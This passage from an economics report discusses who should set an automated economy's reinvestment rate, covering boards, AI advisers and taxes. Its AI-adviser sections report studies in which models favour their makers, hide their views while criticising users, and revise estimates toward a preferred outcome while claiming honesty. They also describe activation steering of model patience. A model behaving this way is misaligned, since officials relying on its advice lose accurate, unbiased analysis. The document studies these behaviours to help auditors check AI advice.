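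The Soviet investment rate of just over 20% wasn't extreme, since the United States invests about 22% of its output today. Much of the suffering came from how the state obtained the resources. In 1929 the black-market price of grain was more than twice what the state paid farmers, and by 1932 it was 28 times as much. Peasants slaughtered their animals, and the available horsepower fell from 27 million horses in 1928 to 16 million by mid-1933. Replacing the lost horses with tractors used about half of the country's high-quality steel in 1932. The planners wasted much of the investment because they couldn't hear from the people who bore its burden.

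The Soviet investment rate continued to rise after 1970, but growth fell to 2% a year by the early 1980s. Some economists say returns diminished because there were too few workers for all the new machines. Allen blames bad investment decisions and the diversion of research to the military. Full automation would remove the shortage of workers, but a government could still build the wrong things.

### China

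China's government has also kept investment high, mostly by indirect means. State banks long paid savers low interest and lent cheaply to state-owned firms. Local governments sold land and borrowed to pay for roads and property development. Pensions and health insurance are thin, and people who move to cities for work often can't use public services there, so households save heavily. As a result, China has invested about 40% of its output for two decades.

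There is good evidence that some of China's investment is wasteful. China invested about 40% of its output in both 2007 and 2024, but its economy grew by 14% in 2007 and 5% in 2024. Each extra unit of yearly output therefore took about 3 units of investment in 2007 and 8 in 2024. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Is China Over-Investing and Does it Matter?*, Lee, Syed and Liu (2012) estimated that investment was already higher than in comparable countries by about 10% of GDP, and that the hidden cost to the rest of the economy was about 4% of GDP a year. Factory prices fell for more than three years from late 2022, a sign that firms could make more than customers would buy.

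This doesn't prove that China fails the golden rule test, under which investment is wasteful if its return is below the growth rate. Growth would have slowed anyway as the workforce shrank and China caught up with richer countries. Chinese households have also become far richer, because a small share of a fast-growing economy can itself grow fast.

The Chinese Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for a significant rise in household consumption as a share of GDP, but set no figure. The prime minister, Wen Jiabao, had already called China's growth unbalanced and unsustainable in 2007, yet household consumption was still only about 40% of GDP in 2024. Local officials, state-owned firms and construction companies benefit from investment, so they have reasons to resist change. A government that gets used to investing heavily may find it hard to stop, even when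 its leaders want to. The danger would be greater in an automated economy, where households would have no wages with which to bargain for a larger share.

### Boards and trustees

A government could give the decision to an independent board, as many do with interest rates. In Britain, ministers set an inflation target of 2%, and a nine-member Bank of England committee votes on the interest rate to meet it. One reason for this arrangement is that politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation for later. They would also be tempted to lower the reinvestment rate before an election so that people could consume more, even though growth would be slower.

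A board could forecast the return on capital, measure the current reinvestment rate and estimate the risk of catastrophe. It could then calculate the reinvestment rate that follows from a given ρ and η. These tasks have right and wrong answers, and people with training and data will usually do them better than voters. AI systems could do some of them (see "Checking the assumptions of AI advisers").

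The board has no special knowledge of what ρ and η should be, or of whether to count foreigners, future people and AI systems. In their review of discounting, Millner and Heal accept that some disagreements about such values will never go away, and they suggest ways to combine people's views. The public or its representatives should do the combining, because the result depends on whose views count and how much.

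The choice of values can also matter more than the forecast. Raising η, which is a value judgment, from 1 to 2 halves the best reinvestment rate, while even a large error about the return usually changes it much less. A parliament that let the board choose η would be giving it most of the decision.

Some of the board's seemingly technical choices are value judgments. If it stops its calculation after 50 years, it ignores everyone who lives later, and if it values a year of life at 4.5 years of consumption, that determines how much growth it will give up for safety. Parliament should approve such numbers, and the board should publish the reinvestment rate that would result from other numbers.

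#### How a board would vote

A board's members might still disagree about values, for example if parliament sets only a range for ρ. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Discounting by committee*, study a series of committees that manage a public asset, each setting consumption only for its own period. If each committee averages its members' preferences, it knows that later committees will depart from its plan, and all of them end up with a plan they consider inefficient. If members vote instead, every committee chooses the median member's plan.

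A majority of a committee's members prefers the result of voting to the result of averaging, whatever weights the average uses. Voting may also give higher average wellbeing by the members' own measures. The economists surveyed by Drupp and colleagues recommended a median ρ of 0.53% and a mean of 1.15%. The mean was higher because a few of them wanted much larger values. With that distribution and an η of 1, voting gives higher average wellbeing than averaging does. With a higher η, averaging does better once returns are high enough, which might include a 20% return. Millner and Heal conclude that governments should probably settle ρ by voting, which would give about 0.5%.

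If a board chooses the median of its members' preferred rates, one extreme appointment usually changes the result little, but two can change it a lot. Suppose five members want to reinvest 30%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 80%, so the board chooses 45%. If a government replaces the two members who want the lowest rates with two who want 80%, the board chooses 80%. Long terms that end in different years would make this harder. Members could also be tempted by jobs in the industry whose growth they control, so a law should restrict them from taking such jobs for some years after they leave the board.

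A board would be harder to hold to account than a central bank. Everyone can see within a few years whether inflation is near 2%, but the 80% path takes 16 years to overtake the 40% path, and by then the members who chose it will have retired. In the meantime, Parliament would have to judge the board by how accurate its forecasts were, such as its forecast of the return.

#### Trustees

Trustees manage property on behalf of others, and the law can require them to consider beneficiaries who aren't born yet. This appeals to anyone who worries that future people have no vote. In 1974 the economist James Tobin described the trustees of a university endowment as "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present".

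But the duty to treat generations equally gives trustees little guidance on growth. Tobin thought that trustees should preserve the endowment's value after inflation and spend the rest of its income. If trustees owned all the machines in the example economy and followed this rule, people would consume all 20 units every year and reinvest nothing. Every generation would be equally well off, but a planner with a ρ of 4% and an η of 2 would reinvest 40%. The trust's founding document would have to specify whether future people are entitled to as much as people have today or to much more, which is the same question of values that a parliament would have to answer for a board. Norway and Alaska already have public funds with rules of this kind (see "Turning the decision into taxes, funds and payout rules").

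### Comparing the deciders

The table assumes a country with working courts and a free press, except in the row on unelected governments.

| Who decides | Information | Accountability | Protection of future people | Risk of capture | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners | Excellent about single projects, poor about the total | To customers and courts, but less as wages disappear | Only what owners want for their heirs | Low while many people own machines, high once a few do | Should choose what to build, but not the total |
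| Voters, in a referendum on one rate | Poor, unless they see what each rate would mean | Nobody to dismiss if the result is bad | Weak, especially if most voters are old | Moderate, through money and misleading campaigns | Good for rare decisions about values, poor for yearly ones |
| Elected parliament | Fair, with good advisers | Strong, through elections | Weak, because elections reward consumption now | Moderate to high, through lobbying | Should choose the values and set the limits |
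| Unelected government | Poor, because officials hide failures | Almost none | Unreliable, since it may invest heavily but badly | Very high, because its rulers answer to nobody | Unacceptable, even if it happens to choose a good rate |
| Board that chooses its own values | Good | Weak, because results take decades | Depends on its members | High, because two appointments can be enough | Too much power for a few people |
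| Trustees with a fixed duty | Good | Moderate, through courts | Strong, if the duty names future people | Moderate, through appointments | Good for managing a public fund, if elected representatives write the duty |
| Board that applies parliament's values | Good | Moderate, if it publishes its forecasts and reasoning | Fair, if parliament sets minimum safeguards | Moderate, with long and staggered terms | Best for setting the yearly rate |

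## Checking the assumptions of AI advisers

A parliament that chooses the values and a board that turns them into a yearly rate will probably both use AI systems for the analysis. An AI adviser can build a growth model in minutes and run it thousands of times. But to tell a minister how much the country should reinvest, it has to make assumptions about ρ, η and several other contested matters, and it may not mention them.

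### What an adviser has to assume

Suppose an adviser takes the example economy, sets ρ at 4% and η at 2, and recommends reinvesting 40%. The table shows what the adviser would recommend if it changed one assumption at a time.

| What changes | New assumption | Recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
| Economic model | The golden rule for an economy with workers | 17% |
| Pure time preference | 0.1% instead of 4% | 50% |
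| Curvature | 1 instead of 2 | 80% |
| What counts as reinvestment | Safety research is maintenance | 33% |
| Whose wellbeing counts | Digital minds count too, and their number grows by 5% a year | 65% |
| What to maximise | Total output instead of wellbeing | 100% |

In the first row, the golden rule's third of total output is 8.3 of 25 units, and 5 of those only replace worn-out machines.

The 33% comes from relabeling some of the spending. If 2 of the 8 reinvested units pay for safety research and the adviser counts them as maintenance, it subtracts them from both investment and net output, so the rate falls from 8 out of 20 to 6 out of 18. The country's spending is unchanged, but the plan would now satisfy a law that capped reinvestment at 35%.

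The mistake in the last row is easy to make, because many climate models measure welfare by adding up the world's discounted output. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) lists this convention as a limitation of its own method. The convention may do little harm when economists compare carbon taxes, but an adviser that maximised output would recommend reinvesting everything, whatever discount rate it used, because new machines are part of output.

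An AI adviser also makes assumptions when it chooses which options to list. A minister who sees only reinvestment rates of 50%, 65% and 80% may choose the middle one without considering 30%. The list may also leave out spending more on safety, sending aid abroad or raising the rate gradually.

Some of these assumptions are defaults in an adviser's software. Epoch AI's model GATE has a default discount rate of 5% and an η of 1.45, which would give a reinvestment rate of 52% in the example economy. Epoch AI explains both choices. It based η on studies of how willing households are to shift their own consumption between years, so this η doesn't measure how much anyone dislikes inequality. Estimates for the US average about 1.7, and Epoch AI chose a lower number because richer households seem more willing to wait.

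The 5% default comes from the range of social discount rates, 3% to 7%, that developed countries apply to future consumption. Those rates already include η × growth, so an adviser that used 5% as ρ in the formula would count growth twice. If the economy behind the 5% grows by 2% a year, ρ is only 2.1%, and the best reinvestment rate is 62% rather than 52%. An adviser that relies on such defaults lets the software's designers choose the values.

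### How patient AI models are

If nobody gives an AI model a value for ρ, the model's own tendencies may influence the value it uses. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 and measured how patient they were when choosing for somebody else.

The researchers asked each model to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the two options half the time. Then they found the yearly interest rate that best explained each model's choices and scored how closely the choices fitted that rate, with 1 as a perfect fit.

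The implied rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column of the table shows the best reinvestment rate the formula gives if these rates are used as if they were ρ, with a return of 20% and an η of 1.

| Model | Implied interest rate | Fit | Reinvestment rate if used as ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 75.5% |
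| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 43.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 43.0% |

The last column is not suitable for setting policy, because an interest rate for one person's money is not a ρ for a society. A user can put $100 in the bank, so a good adviser would turn down any later payment that grows more slowly than a bank deposit, however much the adviser values the future. In the example economy, where everyone can earn 20%, a good adviser would have an implied rate of about 20%, and anyone who used that as ρ would conclude that the country should reinvest nothing. Anyone checking an adviser's work should look for this error, especially if the adviser's ρ is close to a market interest rate. Fish and colleagues leave open whether their rates apply in other settings.

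The experiment does show that the choice of model matters. The researchers repeated part of it with 36 different names for the user. The name made almost no difference, while the choice of model explained 98% of the variation. The version matters too. Google's implied rate roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while Anthropic's fell by more than half between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus. A finance ministry that upgraded its adviser could get a different recommendation even if nothing about the economy had changed.

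The same models differed on equality, which is closer to what η measures. Each one assigned four workers of unequal skill to tasks for 30 rounds and had to balance the company's revenue against equal pay. Paying everyone equally cost about 30% of revenue. On a scale from 0 (equal pay) to 1 (maximum revenue), GPT-4.1 scored 0.00 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.69, while the other 14 scored below 0.35. Claude 4.1 Opus averaged 0.19, but every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so a ministry that asked it once could have got a score in either range.

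The most useful result for a legislator is that the models could follow somebody else's values. When the researchers told them which interest rate the user wanted, all 15 models that took this test chose correctly at least 94% of the time, even though the amounts were close to the point where the two options were equally good. (Google had withdrawn the sixteenth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, before the test.)

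#### Less coherent choices

Other experiments from 2026 are less reassuring. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They offered it $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline between one and five years away. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Among 30 models, only some of the most advanced, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose coherently at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

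Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models obey basic rules of consistency, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Models that reasoned before answering did better, but they still only partly accounted for money losing value over time.

These results don't contradict EconEvals, which mostly tested larger models on very simple questions. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a ministry should use an advanced model with reasoning switched on. A model that answers questions about $100 coherently could still be incoherent in a long policy report, so the ministry should also check the report.

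### How wording and steering change the answer

The way a user asks can change how patient a model is. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choices between earlier and later rewards in 22 languages. Both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, in which speakers can talk about the future without a special verb form. GPT-4 also became more patient when it had to explain its reasoning first. These models are now very old, and the general comparison with people has since reversed. GPT-4 was less patient than people, but the models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than people do.

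*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with prompts that stressed either the future or the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future. The paper proposes using the size of the change in a model's choices between the two kinds of prompt to measure how easily a user can manipulate the model's patience.

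Emotional language can have even larger effects. When Tak and colleagues prompted a model to feel mildly afraid, it never gambled, even at good odds. When they prompted it to feel angry, it accepted more gambles at bad odds. So a minister who writes about the terror of falling behind a rival might get a different plan from one who writes about the danger of losing control of AI.

Somebody with access to a model's internals can change its patience without changing the prompt. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-32B on short-term and long-term answers and calculated the difference. They added or subtracted this difference while the model advised a user whether to take money now or later. Averaged over delays from an hour to ten years, the later payment had to be about 2.7 times the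 earlier one before the unaltered model recommended waiting. This rose to 8.3 times when they steered the model towards the short term and fell to 1.1 times when they steered it towards the long term. At a delay of ten years, the later payment had to be over 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering.

The strongest settings disturbed the model heavily, and the technique requires direct access to it. But a user who sees only the answers couldn't tell that someone had altered the model. A government that relies on an AI adviser should know exactly which version it is using and who can alter it, and should regularly ask it the same test questions.

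### Whether advisers push their own views

An adviser can also favour one side of a dispute without mentioning it. The most recent evidence comes from *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026), which put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The study first made each model choose a side, then asked it in fresh conversations either to argue for a given side or to help a user who already leaned one way.

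All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength, but their advice differed greatly. On the 50 questions about public policy, GPT, Qwen and Ministral mostly agreed with whatever the user believed, while Grok argued more for its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies, but for different reasons. When the researchers forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%.

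Across all subjects, when the researchers described the decision as someone else's, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly if the model had chosen the opposite side, compared with 16% if it had chosen the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose that it had a view. Sonnet disclosed its view in 42% of its critical replies and Grok in 1%.

The study used one English wording for each kind of request, and AI judges scored the replies. The models' replies also pushed a view more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy questions. The reinvestment rate is both a moral and a policy question, so advice about ρ and η may be more slanted than advice about taxes.

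A minister who wants fast growth learns little when an AI adviser agrees, because some models would have agreed with the opposite view too. It would be better to ask for the strongest cases for reinvesting 30% and 80%, since every model in the study could argue both sides.

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, the closest test of a real budget decision, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times for each country. The models gave pensions about 15% on average, while European countries spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. GPT-4o gave pensions only 8%, and Claude gave them the most, 26% in Spain and 20% in Germany. The models gave housing about four times its real share.

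A different budget isn't necessarily worse, and the instructions had mentioned housing shortages in both countries. But governments have promised pensions to people who can no longer earn the money another way, and none of the models came close to protecting them. An adviser that gave as little weight to older people's consumption in the example economy would recommend a higher reinvestment rate than many voters would accept.

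Some models avoid trade-offs. In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) gave ChatGPT the questions that almost 800 climate-policy researchers had answered. It gave effectiveness, efficiency, fairness and feasibility the highest possible score for importance. Someone choosing a reinvestment rate can't do the same for current and future consumption, because the rate trades one against the other. The researchers judged ChatGPT's answers less biased than those of experts from individual disciplines, but thought it gave relevant and irrelevant information about equal weight. They recommend using it to complement expert surveys, not replace them.

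### When the adviser's maker gains from reinvestment

The companies that make AI advisers have a financial interest in the reinvestment rate. If the example economy raises its rate from 40% to 50%, spending on new capacity rises from 8 units to 10, so a company that supplies a fixed share of new capacity sells a quarter more. A human consultant with the same interest would normally have to declare it.

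Models seem to favour AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked advice on what to study, where to invest, which career to choose and what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place, but in only 41% of the investment lists. These figures don't prove bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

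The salary test is stronger evidence because the models' estimates can be checked against actual salaries. The models overestimated salaries by 11% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched other jobs, and all 11 models overestimated AI salaries by more. Changing only the job title to an AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the AI jobs actually paid less than 3% more.

A bias of this size in the forecast return would hardly change the total reinvestment rate. If an adviser forecast a return of 21.5% instead of 20% in the example economy, the best rate would rise only from 40% to 41%. The bias could matter more when a country chooses between data centres and investments that earn almost as much, such as railways.

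Some models also favour the company that made them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. Claude models also described research on job satisfaction as more favourable to changing jobs when the user would be joining Anthropic than when the user would be leaving it, so bias can affect literature reviews as well as numerical estimates.

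*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models play down controversies about their own makers. A score of 1 would mean entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable answers about other companies. Models from xAI, the maker of Grok, scored 0.15.

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests how a bias could enter a risk forecast. They asked models how many spots all the world's giraffes have, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. Claude models often revised their estimates until they crossed the threshold, while stating that they were answering honestly.

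A law might lower the reinvestment rate whenever the estimated chance of extinction exceeds 1% per doubling of the economy. An adviser that favoured growth or caution could then change national policy by giving an estimate of 0.9% instead of 1.1%, or the reverse.

An adviser's bias can also favour the person asking for advice. In one trial in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000, raising the company's income enough to earn its chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The study found that models could treat such a bonus as a business reason for a decision rather than as a conflict of interest. In the same way, an AI might advise a minister facing an election to raise consumption this year.

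There is some evidence that AI advisers favour their own makers, but it is mixed. Betley and colleagues designed their tests mostly on Claude models, which may make those models look worse than others, and they describe many of the biases as small. Switching to another company's model protects against loyalty to one maker, but all the makers gain if a country builds more data centres. The best protection is an analysis simple enough for a person to repeat without any AI system.

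### How to audit a recommendation

Suppose an adviser recommends that the example economy reinvest 75%. A legislator or a board could check this recommendation in five steps.

The first step is to get the adviser's assumptions in writing. These include the model, the forecast return, ρ and η, with a source for each, as well as the definition of reinvestment, whose wellbeing counts, and the options the adviser rejected. The adviser replies that it used the AK model with a 20% return, ρ of 5% and η of 1, and counted only people. The giraffe experiment shows that an adviser's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, so it is safer to ask for forecasts of the return and the danger in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the decision or any legal threshold.

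The next step is to recompute the answer. With these numbers the formula gives (20 − 5)/20, or 75%, so the arithmetic is right. But the adviser took the 5% from a government discount rate for an economy growing by 2% a year. With an η of 1, growth accounts for 2 points of that rate, so the true ρ is 3%. The best reinvestment rate is then 85%, even if the auditor hoped the correction would lower it.

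The third step is to vary the assumptions. These are the best rates for the example economy across a range of defensible values.

| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1% | 99.5% | 50% | 33% |
| ρ = 4% | 80% | 40% | 27% |

The adviser reported only a single figure, 75%, and not this range. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* describes one way to choose a policy when people can't agree on a discount rate. For each rate in the range economists have used, planners calculate how far each policy would fall short of the best one. They then pick the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest.

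Suppose planners agree that ρ is 4% but not whether η is 1 or 2. If they reinvest 40% and η should have been 1, the result is as bad as losing 59% of consumption every year on the best path. If they reinvest 80% and η should have been 2, it is as bad as losing 44%. Reinvesting 65% is the safest choice, because the loss is about 17% in either case. But if they also consider an η of 3, the safest choice falls to about 60%, so whoever decides which values are reasonable still influences the answer.

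The fourth step is to change the adviser and the wording. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI analysts the same data and question, but told some to act as sceptics and others as believers. The share who concluded that the data supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most opposed roles, depending on the dataset. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts with opposing roles tried different analyses and tended to report the ones that suited their role. An auditor should therefore ask to see every analysis an adviser ran, not only the one in its report.

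Asking the same model ten times isn't enough to check its assumptions. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found that each family of models consistently favours particular measures, so much of the disagreement is between families. Human researchers disagree too. In an earlier study that the paper cites, 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy on the same data and couldn't agree whether the effect was positive or negative.

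If one adviser recommends 45% and another 75%, the auditor should find the assumption that separates them, because averaging the two to 60% would hide the reason they disagree. More evidence might settle a disagreement about the forecast return, but if they disagree about η, parliament has to choose.

Finally, the people with the authority to choose should supply the values. Suppose parliament decides on a ρ of 1% and an η of 1.5 and tells every adviser to use them. In the example economy, the formula then gives 63%, and any remaining disagreement between advisers is about facts or arithmetic. The EconEvals results suggest that good models will nearly always follow such instructions, but because they may occasionally fail to, it is worth testing each new version on cases with known answers before relying on it.

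This audit is easy for a one-line formula but harder for a model with hundreds of equations, which officials may be tempted to trust because it looks thorough. If the model's recommendation is far from the formula's, the adviser should have to identify which extra feature, such as land, danger or the cost of expanding quickly, explains the difference.

### Letting an AI system decide

A government could go further and let an AI system set the rate. The system wouldn't face elections, so it would have no votes to gain by raising consumption just before one. It could apply the same ρ and η for decades, whereas each new committee tends to depart from the last one's plan. It could also react quickly. At 16% growth the economy doubles in less than five years, and a parliament that debated the rate only once in that time would often be acting on old figures.

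An AI system might also forecast better than any board, and perhaps one day reason better about ethics. That would be a good reason to publish its arguments, but not to let it overrule people who still disagreed.

The main argument against delegation is that nobody can check whether the system chose the right values. Everyone can see the mistake if it predicts a return of 20% and the return is 12%. But if it chooses an η of 1 when the public would have chosen 2, people give up two thirds of this year's consumption, and nobody will be able to detect the mistake from later statistics.

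Training has given models tendencies that their makers may not have intended. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 leading models from ten companies and found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences between tasks. Many of these preferences had no obvious source in what the companies rewarded during training. An AI decision maker with more consistent preferences would be more predictable, but no more likely to agree with voters.

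The system might also have a stake in the decision, since much of the reinvestment would go into the computing power that AI systems run on. Mazyaki and colleagues found that models that reasoned correctly about time preferences tended to favour the future when they acted as AI decision makers in their own right. The study tested only a few models, and favouring the future isn't the same as favouring AI, but a ministry shouldn't assume that an AI decision maker would be neutral about how fast AI should grow.

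Delegation also makes errors harder to contain. Members of a human board make different mistakes, and voters can replace them. If many ministries or countries used the same model, a flaw in it would affect all of them at once. After some years without practice, officials might no longer be able to do the work themselves, which would make it difficult to take the decision back even if the law allowed it.

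These objections apply much less to the parts of the job that people can check. Once parliament has fixed ρ and η, anyone with a calculator can work out how the rate should change when the return changes. With a ρ of 4% and an η of 2, for example, a fall in the return from 20% to 15% lowers the best rate from 40% to 37%.

Forecasting the return on investment requires judgement, but the accuracy of the forecasts becomes clear within a few years. A board could compare an AI system's forecasts with its own and rely on the system more if it proves more accurate. But a country may never learn whether a 1% risk of catastrophe was really 3%, so the board should make its own estimate and publish its reasons, even if AI systems do most of the analysis.

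## Turning the decision into taxes, funds and payout rules

A board can calculate that the example economy should reinvest 40% of its net output, but that has no effect until a law changes what the owners of the machines do. A government can tax the owners, order them to spend more, or own some of the machines itself. The best option depends partly on whether the owners are people who spend their income or AI systems that don't.

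### When an AI system owns everything

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the extreme case. An AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of it each year on its own ends, which do nothing for people. The state takes a fixed share of the rest in tax and gives it to people to consume. The remainder is next year's capital. This could happen if AI systems pursued goals of their own, and it would roughly describe an economy with a few owners so rich that they hardly valued extra consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare the tax to harvesting from a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

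Suppose the AI spends nothing on itself. The example economy's 100 units of capital earn 20, so the state has 120 units to tax. Let β be the weight people give next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, which is 0.96 if they discount it by 4%. With logarithmic wellbeing (η = 1), we can find the best tax rate t by considering a small change to the plan, as we did for the Keynes–Ramsey rule.

If the state takes one unit less this year, people lose 1/(t × 120) of wellbeing. The unit grows to 1.2 units by next year, when people will be consuming t × 1.2 × (1 − t) × 120. The gain is therefore

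β × 1.2 / (t × 1.2 × (1 − t) × 120)

When we set the gain equal to the loss, the two 1.2s cancel, leaving 1 − t = β. The best tax rate is therefore 1 − β, or 4%. The return on capital doesn't affect this rate when η = 1. A higher return makes waiting more productive but also makes people richer next year, and these two effects cancel.

For other values of η, the same steps give

t = 1 − β^(1/η) × R^(1/η − 1)

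where R is what one unit of capital becomes in a year after the AI's own spending. With β = 0.96, η = 2 and R = 1.2, the best tax is about 11%, which is the example Korinek and Lockwood give.

#### What the tax falls on

A legislator could easily misread these rates, because Korinek and Lockwood call the levy a capital income tax but apply it to capital plus income, which is 120 units. An ordinary income tax would reach only the 20 units of income. A 4% tax takes 4.8 units, or 24% of net output. An 11% tax (10.6% before rounding) takes 12.7 units, or about 63%. A finance ministry that applied 4% to income alone would collect 0.8 units, a sixth of the right amount, and the economy would reinvest 96%.

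The correct taxes leave reinvestment rates of 76% when η is 1 and 37% when η is 2, compared with 80% and 40% from the formula used so far. The rates differ mainly because this model adds the 20% return once a year, while the formula compounds it continuously, which yields about 22% a year.

#### Spending by the AI on itself

In the model, the AI spends a constant share of its wealth each year, whatever the tax rate. The share depends only on how impatient the AI is. The table shows the best tax for three possible shares.

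| AI's spending on itself | η | Best tax | AI uses | People consume | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4% | 0 | 4.8 | 15.2% |
| Nothing | 2 | 10.6% | 0 | 12.7 | 7.3% |
| 4% of capital plus income | 1 | 4% | 4.8 | 4.6 | 10.6% |
| 4% of capital plus income | 2 | 8.7% | 4.8 | 10.0 | 5.2% |
| 10% of capital plus income | 1 | 4% | 12.0 | 4.3 | 3.7% |
| 10% of capital plus income | 2 | 5.7% | 12.0 | 6.2 | 1.8% |

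In the fourth row, the AI uses 4.8 units, people consume 10 and the economy reinvests 5.2. A statistician who counted everything that wasn't reinvested as consumption would report 14.8 units, almost 50% more than people received.

Korinek and Lockwood conclude that an AI aligned with people and working for a nonprofit or a government should spend nothing on itself and give people the share 1 − β directly. No tax is needed in that case.

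This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the AI has logarithmic preferences, so its spending doesn't respond to the tax. An AI more willing to shift its spending between years would respond to a higher tax by using more resources immediately. The second is that the AI can't resist the tax or leave the country. A state that could reliably tax an AI that owned the whole economy might find it simpler to prevent the AI from acquiring the economy in the first place.

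### How each instrument affects the rate

While people still own the machines and spend the income, the state has better options than a harvesting tax. In the table, owners have a pure time preference (ρ) of 4% and an η of 2, so they reinvest 40% without state intervention. Unless otherwise noted, recipients spend the revenue.

| Instrument | Reinvestment rate |
|---|---|
| Consumption tax at a constant rate | 40% |
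| Consumption tax that raises prices by a further 4% each year | 30% |
| 25% tax on capital income | 27.5% |
| 25% tax on capital income, which the state reinvests | 52.5% in the first year |
| Tax on land and other fixed resources | 40% |
| 40% inheritance tax every 30 years | 36% to 40% |
| Owners must spend 15% of their capital a year | 25% |
| State owns half the machines and reinvests 60% of its income | 50% in the first year |

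#### Consumption taxes

A constant consumption tax leaves the reinvestment rate unchanged because it raises prices by the same proportion every year, so owners gain nothing by spending earlier or later. Korinek and Lockwood show that such a tax has the same effect as a one-time tax on existing capital. It changes who consumes but not total consumption. If the tax doubles consumer prices and the state shares out the revenue equally, the transfers pay for 6 of the 12 units consumed.

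The expected change in the tax does affect saving. If owners expect the tax to raise prices by 4% a year, their return on waiting falls from 20% to 16%, and they reinvest 30%. A falling tax would have the opposite effect. A government could steer the whole economy's reinvestment rate this way without owning anything, but owners would have to believe its announcements about future taxes. Trammell and Patel worry that the rich would shift their spending to years when the tax is low.

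Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the US would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to raise all its current tax revenue from consumption. Much higher rates would encourage evasion and lead people to make things at home instead of buying them.

Taxes on AI services can fall on either consumption or investment. A tax on the text a chatbot produces for a household is a consumption tax. The same tax on a factory's use of AI raises production costs, as a tax on chips or robots does. Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting businesses as long as people remain the main consumers.

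#### Capital and inheritance taxes

The 25% tax on capital income lowers the owners' return to 15%, so they reinvest only 5.5 units and consume 9.5. If the state gives its 5 units to people who spend them, the economy reinvests 27.5%. If it reinvests them, the rate is 52.5%. The same tax can therefore push the economy either way, and a law that sets a tax without saying what happens to the revenue has left the reinvestment rate open. (Owners might also save less if they expected to benefit from the state's investments.)

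Korinek and Lockwood prove that if consumption taxes work well, the state can replace a capital income tax with them and leave nobody worse off. They favour capital taxes only when evasion or other problems limit consumption taxes. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth more in an automated economy than it does today, because lower saving would slow growth permanently. They still want a steeply progressive capital tax, because a flat consumption tax doesn't stop ownership from concentrating, for the reasons given in "Leaving the decision to owners".

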